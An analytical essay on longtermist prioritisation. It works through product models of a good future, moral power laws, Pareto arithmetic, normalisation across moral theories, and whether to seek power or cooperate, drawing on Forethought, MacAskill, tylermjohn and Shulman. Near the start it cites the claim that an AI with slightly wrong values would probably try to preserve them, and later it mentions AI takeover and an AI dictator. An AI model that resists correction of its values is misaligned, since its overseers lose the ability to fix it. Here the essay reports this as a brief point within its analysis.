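This looks like claim A, that a very good future needs many things to go right at once, applied to a new list of fronts. If all ten conditions are necessary and each independently has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is only 11%. But that chance is the same however many moral questions the society later has to answer. Raising the chance of meeting one condition from 80% to 81% raises the chance of meeting them all by about 0.13 percentage points, which is a reasonable return for work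 on a single front.

The conditions are also less demanding than the original fronts. People with very different values can support peace and scientific progress, but they may never agree on the ideal population size. A society that reflects well can also correct some of its other mistakes. Forethought makes a similar point about AI, arguing that an AI with a slightly flawed way of reasoning about morality might correct it, while one with slightly wrong values would probably try to preserve them.

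The person working on digital minds could therefore try to make the first laws about them temporary, a more modest goal than finding the correct law. Forethought suggests that important new laws should expire unless lawmakers renew them. Thomas Jefferson defended this idea when he argued that every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, started with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. One drawback is that rival groups might spend enormous resources fighting for influence each time a law came up for renewal.

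### One decision-maker or many

If the fronts do better when they rise and fall together, it might be best to let one person decide everything. MacAskill draws this conclusion from the product model in Forethought's essay on practical steps. Many separate decision-makers will almost certainly get some fronts right and others wrong, whereas a single one might get them all right. That chance could make a single decision-maker the better choice, even if they do somewhat worse on each front on average.

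In the toy model, the single decision-maker could do much worse on each front than five independent decision-makers and still produce a future of about the same expected value. Suppose his one score for all five fronts is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.72. He averages only 0.36 on each front, while they average 0.5, but the expected value of the future is about 1/32 in both cases.

MacAskill finds the argument intriguing but doesn't recommend acting on it. It conflicts with the rest of his essay, which mostly favours spreading power more widely. He thinks the argument needs more investigation first, because centralised power has a terrible record.

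He also gives reasons to be wary of seeking power for oneself, even with good intentions. Other people will resist someone who tries to take a larger share, so it is usually more effective to work for things they want too. People who didn't know who would end up with power would prefer arrangements that made everyone better off. And a person who gains power may give in to temptation, lose touch with honest critics, or discover that her noble motives were never as strong as she believed.

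The argument is also weak because giving every decision to one person doesn't guarantee that the scores will match. He could be wise about political freedom and completely wrong about digital minds. If his mistakes on different fronts are independent, he gets none of the benefit of correlation. The toy model also has no scores below zero, so it leaves out the worst things a tyrant could do.

Forethought reports that a surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* thought even a global dictator would probably discover what is good and bring it about. That view relies on a kind of moral convergence Forethought considers unlikely, and with only one person in power, nobody with better values could bargain. Many decision-makers with good advice and open debate could get some of the same correlation between fronts, and those with better values could still bargain.

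### Saving a badly run world

Survival and quality may also have a common cause, which can make preventing a catastrophe less valuable than it seems. Forethought illustrates this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run.

| | Well run | Badly run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing (expected value given survival) | 19% | 1% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe | 2% | 38% | 20% |

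Suppose someone learns that a catastrophe would have happened if she hadn't prevented it. That is 19 times more likely in a badly run world, so the probability that she lives in one rises from 50% to 95%. Expected Flourishing falls to

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 19% = 1.9%

The future she saved is worth only about a fifth of the 10% she would have expected.

The size of this discount depends on which world the work helps. If she removes one percentage point of risk in both worlds, perhaps by deflecting asteroids, she adds 0.01 × 10% = 0.001 to the expected value, and there is no discount. If she removes 1.9 points in the badly run world and 0.1 in the well-run one, the average reduction is the same, but she adds only 0.00019. Work on digital minds is discounted in the same way if it mostly helps in worlds where everything else is going badly.

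The correlation could also be negative. Nobody knows how much a given amount of computation could achieve with the best possible software. If it could achieve a great deal, AI may become dangerous sooner, but the same computation could support a much more valuable future. Someone who prevented an AI takeover would then have reason to expect a better future than before. Forethought thinks the argument about badly run worlds is stronger, but accepts that this is debatable.

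Work on quality can face a related difficulty, because it has value only if humanity survives. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely*, a reply to the *Better Futures* series, argues that if survival is unlikely, the worlds that survive will probably be strange. Perhaps a coup or an attack on data centres stopped AI development, or civilisation collapsed and people lost most of their knowledge. Such worlds are hard to plan for, and whatever saved them might also have undone earlier reforms.

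A policy that helps in one of these worlds could do harm in another. For example, giving governments more power over AI companies might be good if humanity survived because governments acted unusually wisely, but bad if it survived only because a foolish war interrupted AI development. This problem is much smaller if survival is likely. In Forethought's example, where the chance of survival is 80%, learning that humanity survived raises the probability of a well-run world only from 50% to 61%.

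## If a few uses of resources hold most of the value

In the product model, a bad enough failure on one front ruins the whole future. In the rival picture mentioned at the start, each resource, such as a star, goes to some use, and the future's value is the sum of the values of those uses. Such a future falls short if most of its resources go to uses worth very little compared with the best one.

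### The moral power laws hypothesis

The post *Power Laws of Value* is the main source for this view. tylermjohn, who has a background in philosophy, wrote it for the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), a week of posts on whether extra effort should go to preventing extinction or to improving the futures where humanity survives.

His hypothesis, Moral Power Laws, is about the states of the world that people like for their own sake and want to bring about or keep, weighted by how strongly people want them. He claims that moral value follows a power law across these states, so a few of them matter many orders of magnitude more than the rest.

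He suggests picturing a graph. The horizontal axis orders the things people like from least to most valuable, with more popular things taking up more of its width. The height of the line shows moral value. If the hypothesis is true, the line stays close to zero across almost the whole graph and rises sharply at the right-hand edge.

The weighting matters because nearly all ways of arranging matter are worthless, which isn't a problem if nobody would choose them. The hypothesis implies that the most valuable arrangements are rare even among those people would choose. If people's desires decide how the future's resources are used, and those desires don't move towards what matters most, nearly all the resources will go to low-value uses, on the flat part of the graph. tylermjohn suggests that humanity might capture as little as 10⁻²⁰ of the value it could have achieved.

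His main reason is that it would be a strange coincidence if the things people are attached to were also the best things possible. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, enough for 430 rats or a vast number of nematode worms. He thinks one of these options is probably far better than the others, though people disagree about which. With a thousand times as many neurons, the options would include a thousand people or a single mind much larger than any that has existed. It would be surprising if the best size for a brain were exactly the human size, but people are very fond of human brains, and few want to create anything else.

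Someone who cares only about pleasure might prefer *hedonium*, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. tylermjohn cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that ideal computers could use matter about 10²⁰ times as efficiently as brains do. Most of what a brain does has little to do with pleasure, which could widen the gap further.

Biology has so far kept people from acting on most of these differences. With advanced technology, the owners of a star could use its energy to run computers that feel nothing, 10²⁰ human minds, one godlike mind, or 10⁴⁰ brief flashes of pleasure. In the comments, tylermjohn guesses that about three-quarters of everything will be computers anyway, because they are so useful. Converting the remaining quarter to computers would make the world only a third better, so nearly all the value depends on what the computers run. He is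 particularly worried that the computers won't be conscious.

A commenter pointed out that people could lose nearly all of the future's value whether they settle the stars in biological bodies or as digital minds. Using biological bodies would be a very inefficient use of resources if digital minds turn out to matter, and settling as digital minds would create nothing of value if those minds turn out not to be conscious.

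tylermjohn thinks other moral views have the same structure. Someone who values variety might think a thousand identical objects are worth no more than one. Someone who thinks, like John Stuart Mill, that some pleasures are of a higher kind than others could lose most of the value by slightly misjudging where the boundary lies. Another commenter replied that sharp boundaries are weak evidence for the hypothesis. They show that value can change suddenly, but half of all the options might be on the good side of the boundary.

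### How low could the future score?

tylermjohn names several views that would weaken the effect or remove it. Value might rise very slowly once there are, say, a trillion people. Survival would then still matter a great deal, but the use of distant galaxies would matter much less. Some futures might also be impossible to compare with each other.

People who deny that there are objective moral facts can raise a different objection. If value depends on what we care about, and we came to care about those things on Earth, we may have no settled preference between hedonium and some slightly different pattern of computation. Further reflection would then never lead us to think that choosing the wrong one was a disaster. tylermjohn calls this a good objection and doesn't know whether it succeeds. Thinking about unfamiliar minds did change his own views, though, and he came to believe that all insect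 life together is more valuable than the human species.

Trade between people with different values could also preserve much of the future's value, as the previous section explained. tylermjohn says we can get a kind of lower bound on how good the future will be by multiplying the chance of nearly ideal trade by the share of resources held by people with the right values.

This kind of reasoning makes it hard to defend 10⁻²⁰ as an expected value. When MacAskill questioned him in the comments, tylermjohn made up odds to illustrate how he might be too pessimistic. He supposed a 1 in 30 chance that people with his general outlook would all agree on what is best, and that 1 in 20 powerful people would come to share that outlook. On those odds, people who agree on what is best would hold an expected 1/600 of all resources. If they spent it on the best use, the expected value of the future would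 be at least 0.0017, which is more than 10¹⁷ times his original figure. To expect only 10⁻²⁰, one would have to be almost certain that nobody with a noticeable share of resources will ever pursue the best use.

Here too, a future with a tiny score could be far better than the world today. One commenter thought the hypothesis was hardly pessimistic, since it implies the future could be even better than we imagine. The researcher Anders Sandberg, whose comments tylermjohn passed on, also doubted that missing the maximum must be a disaster.

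### The arithmetic of a power law

The simplest power law is the *Pareto distribution*, named after an economist who found the pattern among large incomes and fortunes. If the least valuable use is worth *m*, the chance that a randomly chosen use is worth more than *x* is

P(X > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^α

Farmer and Geanakoplos (2008), in *Power laws in economics and elsewhere*, call α the *tail exponent*. The lower it is, the more common extreme values are. Doubling *x* always multiplies the chance of exceeding it by 2^(−α). If α is 1.16, about 45% of the uses that exceed any given value also exceed twice that value. With a bell curve, that share would fall sharply with each doubling.

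If α is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, because rare and enormous values add so much to it. If α is greater than 1, we can work out how much of the total value the best uses hold. A use belongs to the top fraction *q* if it is worth more than some threshold *t*, where (*m*/*t*)^α = *q*. Integrating over all the uses above *t* and dividing by the total gives (*m*/*t*)^(α−1). Since *m*/*t* = *q*^(1/α), this means

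share held by the top *q* = *q*^(1 − 1/α)

An α of 1.16 gives the familiar rule that the top fifth holds about 80% of the total.

| α | Share of the top 20% | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 45% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 22% | 1% |
| 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 15% |
| 1.05 | 93% | 80% | 52% |

A commenter on tylermjohn's post observed that there is presumably a best possible state of the world, so the distribution must stop somewhere. Farmer and Geanakoplos likewise note that real power laws usually hold only within a certain range. Where the distribution stops greatly affects how far the future falls short. With an α of 1.16, if the best use of resources is 100 times as valuable as the worst, a random use is worth on average about 4% of the best. If the best use is a million times as valuable, that average falls to about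 0.0006%, although the top fifth's share of the value rises only from 62% to 78%. So even if we know that value follows something like an 80/20 rule, we know little about how much of it the future will miss.

Commenters also complained that people often say "power law" when they mean any distribution with a heavy tail. tylermjohn agreed that he hadn't argued for a power law in particular, and said his main point didn't depend on one.

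Moorhouse and MacAskill make only the weaker claim that value per unit of resources is probably heavy-tailed. On linear moral views, some arrangement of matter must produce the most value for the resources it uses, and an ideal civilisation would repeat it as often as possible. That arrangement might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

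They add that if we are uncertain whether the distribution has a heavy tail, our combined distribution still has one. This is true, but it doesn't imply that most uses of resources would probably be far worse than the best. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the distribution has a heavy tail and a 90% chance that all likely uses are within a factor of two of each other. The combined distribution has a heavy tail, with every extreme value coming from the 10% case, but there is still a 90% chance that almost any use of the resources would achieve at least half the value of the best likely use.

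### Partial credit

Suppose 1% of all resources go to the best use, which would be worth 1 if it received everything, and the other 99% go to uses worth 0.001 on the same scale. The value of the future is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

Moving one more percent to the best use raises the value of the future to 0.021, nearly doubling it. In general, moving a share *d* from a use worth *v* to the best use adds *d* × (1 − *v*). The gain depends on how that share would otherwise have been used, but not on how the rest is used.

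The next table shows this by changing the value of the remaining 98% of resources.

| Value per unit of the other 98% | Future before | Future after | Absolute return | Proportional return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 0.118 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 2% |

In the product model, when the other fronts get worse, the proportional return on a given improvement stays the same but the absolute return shrinks. Here, the absolute return stays the same and the proportional return grows, so Shulman's worry that other failures will erase the gains from one person's work doesn't apply.

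This result comes from adding up the value of separate regions, which a power law across whole worlds doesn't require. In the comments, tylermjohn mentions a possible view on which humanity achieves nothing unless it uses every star correctly, forever. On that view, good worlds would be extremely rare and valuable, but partial success would have no value.

Adding up value across regions also makes it easy to include uses that are worse than nothing. If 1% of resources went to something as bad as the best use is good, it would cancel the value of 1% devoted to the best use. Preventing that bad use would be worth as much as devoting another 1% to the best one.

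Partial credit works differently again if the best use of resources can absorb only a limited amount. Suppose there are many such opportunities, and people fill the best ones first. The forum discussion *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* shows that if the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, the value of one more unit of spending is proportional to total spending raised to the power −1/α.

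Adding up those falling returns gives the top-share formula again. With an α of 1.16, the best-spent 1% of resources achieves 53% of the possible value, and the next 1% adds only about 5 percentage points. A civilisation could therefore reach a mostly-great future with a small part of its resources. Extra work would be worth much less once other people had filled the best opportunities.

### Finding the best use and winning it a share

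To do much good in this picture, someone has to identify the best use and get resources to it. A group's expected contribution is roughly its chance of being right multiplied by its share of resources. Suppose a group will control 1% of all resources and has a 10% chance of having identified the best use. If its choice is worth almost nothing when wrong, the group adds about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the expected value of the future. Research that raises the chance of being right to 20% would double that, and so would a second 1% of resources.

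Looking at more possibilities can help a lot when the tail is heavy. Sandberg suggested that if people keep discovering new values at a steady rate, the best one found so far will improve roughly in proportion to the number found. This is about right when α is close to 1. In general, the best of *n* discoveries grows roughly as *n*^(1/α), until it approaches the maximum. Ten times as many discoveries would make the best one about seven times better if α is 1.16, but only about twice as good if α is 3. People would also have to recognise the best value when they found it, which may be much harder than thinking of it.

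Winning a share can bring people into conflict. tylermjohn takes a deliberately cynical view of attempts to change the long-term future, describing them as power grabs by people with particular values. Many people want power now, but few care who controls distant galaxies in a million years. He therefore thinks it may be easier to pursue changes that don't shift any power until later.

The conflict becomes severe if even small differences in values would lose almost all of the future's value. MacAskill asked tylermjohn whether he would rather let MacAskill arrange the whole universe as MacAskill thought best, or accept a 99.9% chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of arranging it himself. tylermjohn replied that he generally liked MacAskill's values but might have to value his own judgement "nonillions" of times as much, where a nonillion is 10³⁰. Anyone who finds this hard to believe has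 a reason to think that the best use of resources is not so much better than what other thoughtful people would choose.

The person working on digital minds may not need to compete for resources if she can bargain with the owners of those resources to treat digital minds better. tylermjohn also suggests this kind of trade. In the example above, raising the value of the ordinary 99% from 0.001 to 0.011 would do as much good as winning another 1% for the best use. Making the lives of ordinary digital minds ten times better would do nearly as much good, without anyone giving up resources.

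But partial credit doesn't guarantee a large return. One percent of the reachable universe is 200 million galaxies. If her career secured a millionth of all resources for the best use, she would add 0.000001 to the value of the future. By comparison, raising one front by 0.01 in the toy product model with five fronts adds about 0.0006. Claim B, that effort on any single front returns little, could still be true of her if a share of the future is very hard to win.

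### How multiplication produces heavy tails

The two pictures are compatible because factors can multiply within each use even if the values of different uses add up. Suppose a use of resources has ten independent attributes, such as whether the minds are conscious, whether they are free and whether their lives are varied. Each attribute has a 50% chance of being right, and each wrong one divides the value by ten.

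| Attributes wrong | Share of all uses | Value of each use | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1 | 38.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1 | 38.6% |
| 2 | 4.4% | 0.01 | 17.3% |
| 3 or more | 94.5% | 0.001 or less | 5.5% |

About 1% of the uses in the example hold 77% of the value, even though the example doesn't assume a heavy tail. The best uses are rare and valuable because so many attributes have to be right in them.

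Farmer and Geanakoplos explain why products often behave like this. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The sum of many independent terms usually approaches a bell curve, so the product approaches a lognormal distribution. If its spread is large enough, a lognormal can look almost the same as a power law over a very wide range, though its tail eventually becomes thinner.

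Small changes to the process can produce a true power law, such as setting a floor that stops the value from getting too close to zero, adding a random amount at each step as well as multiplying, or stopping the multiplication at a random time. To illustrate random stopping, suppose each improvement to a way of life doubles its value, and there is always a 45% chance that people will make another before settling down permanently. The chance of at least *n* doublings is then 0.45ⁿ, which gives a power law with an exponent of about 1.15. *A Brief History of Generative Models for Power Law and Lognormal Distributions* (Mitzenmacher, 2003) finds that the two distributions "connect quite naturally", and that the debate over which one fits better has a long history in many fields.

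So even if a few uses are far better than the rest, the product model could still be right about each use. The returns on focused effort depend on whether every settlement makes the same mistakes.

With the ten attributes above, the average use is worth about 0.0025. Raising the chance of getting one attribute right from 50% to 60% everywhere adds only about 0.0004 to the value of the future. Now suppose a group controls 1% of the resources and has nine of its ten attributes right. Correcting the last one raises the value of its share from 0.001 to 0.01, which adds over 20 times as much. Getting everything right in one place can therefore do more good than making one thing slightly better everywhere, although this comparison favours the small group by assuming it has already got nine difficult questions right.

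### Multipliers in one person's choices

*Effectiveness is a Conjunction of Multipliers* (Kwa 2022) describes the same pattern at a much smaller scale. Its example is Ana, an imaginary software engineer who earns $150,000 a year and spends a tenth of it on socks for her colleagues. Kwa estimates how much more good she could do by changing her plan one step at a time.

| Change | Multiplier | Total so far |
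|---|---|---|
| Give the socks to local homeless people | 40 | 40 |
| Give them to the world's poorest people | 10 | 400 |
| Give cash instead of socks | 2 | 800 |
| Give malaria nets instead of cash | 8 | 6,400 |
| Help farmed animals instead of people | 10 | 64,000 |
| Earn $600,000 a year | 4 | 256,000 |
| Donate 80% of her income | 8 | 2,048,000 |
| Take a risky path, such as founding a charity or a company | 10 | 20,480,000 |

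If Ana makes every change except the last, she does about two million times as much good as she did with the socks, but loses 90% of what she could have achieved. Kwa concludes that she must make every change to get more than half of the maximum. He also thinks good judgement matters more than total dedication, because someone who works 60% of the hours might still do 60% of the good, while someone who misses a large multiplier could do less than 10%.

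A commenter pointed out that whether Ana needs to make every change depends on how large the multipliers are. If she missed a change with a multiplier of only 1.5, she would still have two-thirds of the maximum, so she should concentrate on the changes with large multipliers. Likewise, an attribute of a good future deserves much less attention if getting it wrong loses only a third of the value than if it loses nine-tenths.

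Others in the discussion thought real multipliers were much less extreme. Giving away socks also has indirect effects, and one commenter guessed that these might be at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity. Adding even a small amount for side effects keeps a plan's estimated value from falling close to zero, so the ratio between the best plan and the worst could be closer to a thousand than to 20 million. Side effects might also be harmful, and a list of multipliers doesn't account for that.

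Ana can make all eight changes herself, and the animals she helps are better off whatever other donors do. A small group with its own share of the future's resources would be in a similar position if it could choose its own laws and way of life. Someone trying to improve one law for a whole civilisation has to rely on other people to get the rest right.

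## Where to work when the right model is unknown

The person who wants to spend her career on digital minds doesn't know how many fronts there are, how they combine, or how closely they are connected. She can still estimate the expected value of her work by averaging what it would add under each model, weighted by the probability that the model is true. Even a model she thinks is probably false can determine her choice if her work would achieve far more under that model than under the others.

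### The case for sturdier futures

Shulman's objection in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* uses this kind of reasoning. He contrasts hopelessly fragile futures with one in which better reasoning, better bargaining and greater wealth systematically lead people to get things right. Success there would mean reaching the optimum, so he would rather protect that kind of future from disruption. His example is a permanent dictatorship under a human or AI ruler who acts on whims or starts out with very bad values.

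Suppose she is 90% confident that the future is fragile and on course for only 10⁻¹⁰ of the value of a best feasible future. She gives the other 10% to a *convergent* future, in which people will come to the correct moral view and act on it unless something stops them. She can either multiply the value of the fragile future by ten, or raise the chance that the convergent future succeeds by 1 in 100,000:

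- work on the fragile future adds 0.9 × (10⁻⁹ − 10⁻¹⁰), or about 10⁻⁹
- work on the convergent future adds 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁶

The second option is over 1,000 times better, although multiplying a future's value by ten would be a huge achievement. The first option would be better only if she were more than 99.99% sure that the future is fragile.

This is advice about what to do, so she should still be 90% confident that the future will fall far short. Shulman's argument favours working on futures that would go well but face a serious threat. A future's high value isn't enough to justify that work, because if the convergent future already had a 99.9999% chance of success, nobody could raise that chance by more than one in a million.

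### Five fronts or a hundred

MacAskill first replied that the objection depends on the number of fronts. To see how much, suppose the same effort could raise either the average score on one front or the convergent future's chance of success by 0.00001. She is still 90% confident that the future is fragile, and each front averages 0.5, as in the toy model.

| Fronts in the fragile future | Expected gain from work on one front | Expected gain from protecting the convergent future |
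|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻³⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |

With five fronts, the two kinds of work are within a factor of two in value, so she could reasonably choose whichever she is better at. With ten, protecting the convergent future is over 50 times better, and with a hundred the gap is far larger.

She probably doesn't know the number of fronts either. If she thinks five and a hundred are equally likely, her expected gain from work on one front is half what it would be if she were sure there were five, because the possibility of a hundred adds practically nothing. So she should plan her work as if there were five. A serious chance that the future is hopelessly fragile reduces the value of her work only in proportion to that chance.

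MacAskill suggested that there may be a "sweet spot" where value is multiplicative but the number of factors is fairly small. The arithmetic doesn't quite support this, since the return on one person's work keeps rising as the number of factors falls, all the way down to one. A sweet spot would need some further explanation, such as crowding. If only one problem obviously stood between humanity and a great future, perhaps so many people would work on it that one more would hardly matter.

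### Aiming at the right worlds

MacAskill's suggestion of aiming at worlds where every other front has gone right also depends on the number of fronts. If each front either succeeds or fails, independently and with equal chances, exactly one of five fronts fails in about 16% of futures. With a hundred fronts, this happens in about 1 future in 10²⁸, so there are almost no such worlds to aim at.

With five fronts, though, aiming can help a lot. Suppose a broad plan adds one percentage point to the chance of success for digital minds in every future, while a narrow plan adds four points, but only in futures where the other four fronts succeed. The narrow plan does nothing in fifteen futures out of sixteen, but it adds four times as much expected value because the broad plan's extra successes in those fifteen futures are worth nothing.

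His other suggestion was to improve the fronts in a correlated way. In the toy model with five fronts, adding one percentage point to the chance that all the fronts share a single score raises the expected value by

0.01 × (1/6 − 1/32) = 0.0014

Raising one front's average by 0.01 adds only 0.0006. With a hundred fronts, that extra percentage point still adds about 0.0001, while improving a single front adds practically nothing. If there are very many fronts, work on quality has a noticeable absolute return only when it improves whatever connects them.

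Moorhouse pointed out that such work could look like what Shulman was recommending. A whimsical dictator would break the link between good reasoning and good decisions on every front at once, so keeping him out of power preserves the correlation. There is therefore less disagreement than there first seemed to be. Whether anyone should also work on a particular front, such as the law on digital minds, depends mostly on how likely it is that there are only a few fronts.

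### When the future is easy because ethics is undemanding

A future could be sturdy because people converge on the correct moral view, or because the correct view is easygoing and counts many different futures as mostly great. MacAskill accepts Shulman's argument in the first case but rejects it in the second.

With convergence, we use one moral theory to value both the fragile future and the sturdy one, so 10⁻⁹ and 1 are on the same scale. The two numbers come from different theories with easygoing ethics, so before we can compare them we have to decide how much a unit on one theory's scale is worth on the other's.

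Suppose she gives equal credence to a linear view, on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, and an easygoing view, on which it is worth 0.8. She can choose between two projects. *Protecting* moves one percentage point of probability from extinction to common-sense utopia. *Aiming higher* turns common-sense utopia into a best feasible future in one case in a thousand. The table compares the projects, first with the two views' scales set equal at the best feasible future, then with them set equal at common-sense utopia.

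| What the two theories agree on | Project | Gain on the linear view | Gain on the easygoing view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a best feasible future (1) | Protecting | 0.000001 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Value of a best feasible future (1) | Aiming higher | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
| Value of common-sense utopia (0.8) | Protecting | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Value of common-sense utopia (0.8) | Aiming higher | 8 | 0.0002 | 4 |

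Protecting is almost seven times better on the first method, and aiming higher is 500 times better on the second. The methods differ only in how much each theory counts toward the result. Under both methods, aiming higher is 1,000 times better on the linear view, and protecting is 40 times better on the easygoing view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that setting the scales equal at the best feasible future is a mistake, though it looks natural. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone using this method would then have given the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in ordinary choices, because any good of a known size had become a much smaller share of the best feasible future. It seems absurd that a theory on which size matters should lose influence when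 the universe turns out to be bigger.

They prefer two other methods. *Variance normalisation* adjusts the scales so that the value of possible outcomes varies by the same amount on every theory, which stops any theory from having higher stakes in general. The *pairwise* method links two theories' scales at a point where the theories plausibly agree.

To show how much the choice matters, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine dividing one's credence equally between three utilitarian views. One has no limits on value, one has an upper and a lower limit, and one has only an upper limit. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the first two and −10,000 on the view with only an upper limit. They then compare two options:

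- The *safety-focused* option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, 5% of eutopia and 5% of extinction.
- The *upside-focused* option gives a 70% chance of eutopia, 20% of extinction and 10% of dystopia.

Suppose we treat eutopia and dystopia as the best and worst feasible futures, and set the value of the best at 1 on every view. The safety-focused option then scores 0.53 on average, and the upside-focused option scores about −333, nearly all of which comes from the view with only an upper limit.

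The pairwise method starts with the two views that count bad things without limit, the unlimited view and the view with only an upper limit. If the worst future is equally bad on both, the best future must be worth 10,000 on the unlimited view. The two limited views have the same ceiling, so the best future is worth 1 on both. The upside-focused option now scores about 1,670 and the safety-focused option about 170. With variance normalisation, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safety-focused option only slightly ahead.

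They draw only modest conclusions from this. On the methods they find most plausible, the difference between extinction and a best feasible future counts for more on the unlimited view than on the limited ones. So the chance that ethics is easygoing is a poor reason to ignore futures that would be fragile if it isn't. But if a method always favours the theory with the largest numbers, a small credence in an extreme enough theory could control every decision. Someone unwilling to accept that has reason to prefer something like variance normalisation. Under that method, the person in the example may find that protecting and aiming higher are much closer in value than either half of the table suggests.

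### Why a huge shortfall doesn't settle the matter

The critic of the *Better Futures* series mentioned earlier took an expected value of 10⁻²⁰ as a reason to prioritize work on quality far above work on survival, the opposite of Shulman's conclusion.

Two hundred independent fronts with an average score of 0.794 would give an expected value of 10⁻²⁰, given survival. If the chance of survival is 80%, a percentage point of quality is then worth 8 × 10¹⁹ times as much as a percentage point of survival. But no one could gain a percentage point of quality by working on one front, however hard they worked.

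If she made one of the two hundred fronts perfect, the value of the future would rise by 26%, from 10⁻²⁰ to 1.26 × 10⁻²⁰. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it by 25%. Complete success on one front is therefore worth about as much as complete success on survival, which is a large gain but not an astronomical one. To raise the future's value to even 0.01, people would have to raise the average score on all two hundred fronts from 0.794 to about 0.977. Adding more fronts makes a percentage point of quality more valuable compared with survival, but it also makes that point harder to gain, and the two effects cancel.

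The inference is stronger if one action can improve all the fronts together. Raising two hundred scores by 1% each would multiply the value of the future by seven, far more than anyone could achieve by protecting survival. But that value would still be only 7 × 10⁻²⁰, so Shulman's objection would apply in full. Forethought is more convincing when it writes that the case for improving the future "stands or falls" with how compelling the concrete actions are.

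### Seeking power or working with others

There is a more self-serving response to a narrow target. If a great future needs almost exactly the right values, and other people won't come to share hers, perhaps she should gather as much power as she can and use it herself. Forethought considers this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* and distinguishes three situations, all assuming good conditions for reflection:

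- *No convergence:* beings with different preferences almost never reach the same moral view.
- *Human convergence:* humans mostly agree with each other in the end, but aliens and AIs don't agree with them.
- *Broad convergence:* a fairly large share of humans, aliens and AIs reach the same view.

Many people believe in human convergence, or in a version limited to their own country or religion. Forethought thinks this is the least likely of the three. If the target is very narrow, the preferences humans share are too vague to lead them all to it. Something else would have to, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view or something in good experiences that reveals their value, and it would probably lead other beings there too.

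The argument for seeking power is strongest if there is no convergence. Suppose someone has a billionth of all the power in the world, about eight times an equal share. Forethought supposes that the future is then on track for 10⁻⁸ of the value it would have if she had all the power. MacAskill explains in a note that this is more than her share of power because she might influence some major decisions or trade with people who want other things. If she spends her life increasing her power a hundredfold, the future reaches 10⁻⁶ of that value, a gain of about one part in a million.

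If there is broad convergence, the chance of survival is 80%, and the expected value given survival is 0.1, she could match that one-in-a-million gain by raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 (0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001), or by raising the value given survival by slightly more than one in a million. Forethought thinks that a person who devotes her life to either can do better than this. Raising the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 isn't outlandish. If ten thousand people together reduced the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, their average contribution would be that large.

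That comparison leaves out how likely each situation is. If she is 90% sure that there is no convergence, power-seeking has an expected gain of 9 × 10⁻⁷. Cooperative work that gains the same one in a million under convergence has an expected gain of 10⁻⁷, so it would need to be nine times as effective to match power-seeking. Forethought's thresholds are right only if the two situations are about equally likely.

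The result also depends heavily on how much power a person starts with, as MacAskill admits in another note. Suppose someone has a thousandth of all power, can increase it tenfold, and again gets ten times as much value as his share of power would suggest. The value of the future by his standards would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. That gain of 0.09 is 90,000 times larger than hers, and few people could do as much good by working on survival. So the argument is reassuring for ordinary people but offers little protection against those whose ambitions are most dangerous. The case against those ambitions has to rest on other grounds, such as the terrible record of centralised power.

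Forethought's second reason to focus on broad convergence, which it calls much more debatable, is that one might care more about what happens in that scenario. MacAskill thinks that without convergence, his own values after reflection would probably be closer to today's common sense and less concerned with distant galaxies, so less would be at stake for him. This reason also addresses a gap in the calculation, which treats the best future by one person's standards as equal in value to the best future on a view that many kinds of beings would share. The reason doesn't apply to someone who would care just as much about distant galaxies either way.

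### How many kinds of work deserve support

A single person has to pick one line of work, but a community or a large funder can support several. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) examines how far such support should extend. *Longtermism* is roughly the view that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future. The usual argument for it is that reducing a few risks from advanced technology, such as engineered pandemics, would do enormous good.

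According to Greaves and Tarsney, that argument supports only *minimal longtermism*, which says that philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers should direct significantly more resources to those risks. *Expansive longtermism* makes three bolder claims:

- There are many different ways to greatly improve the far future.
- Effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision that nearly everyone makes.
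- Both claims would stay true for decades even if people devoted over half of world GDP to the far future.

The case for working on digital minds depends on something like the claim that there are many ways to help. Greaves and Tarsney think the options go beyond direct work on technological risks. They find it plausible that donors could do more good by investing their money for future philanthropists to spend, and that encouraging space settlement could be worthwhile. They are unconvinced by popular proposals to speed up economic growth, because on Earth this would mostly bring people to the same plateau sooner.

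They are very uncertain about attempts to improve moral values and institutions, the category closest to her work. People have been trying to change these for thousands of years in competing directions, no clear mechanism makes improvements last, and any estimate of the benefits depends heavily on subjective judgement. In a note, they suggest starting with a strong presumption that any given choice hardly affects humanity's long-term prospects, and adjusting it only a little when the evidence is ambiguous. Crowding is less of a concern for digital minds, a young subject with few people working on it, but it is just as unclear whether improvements there would last.

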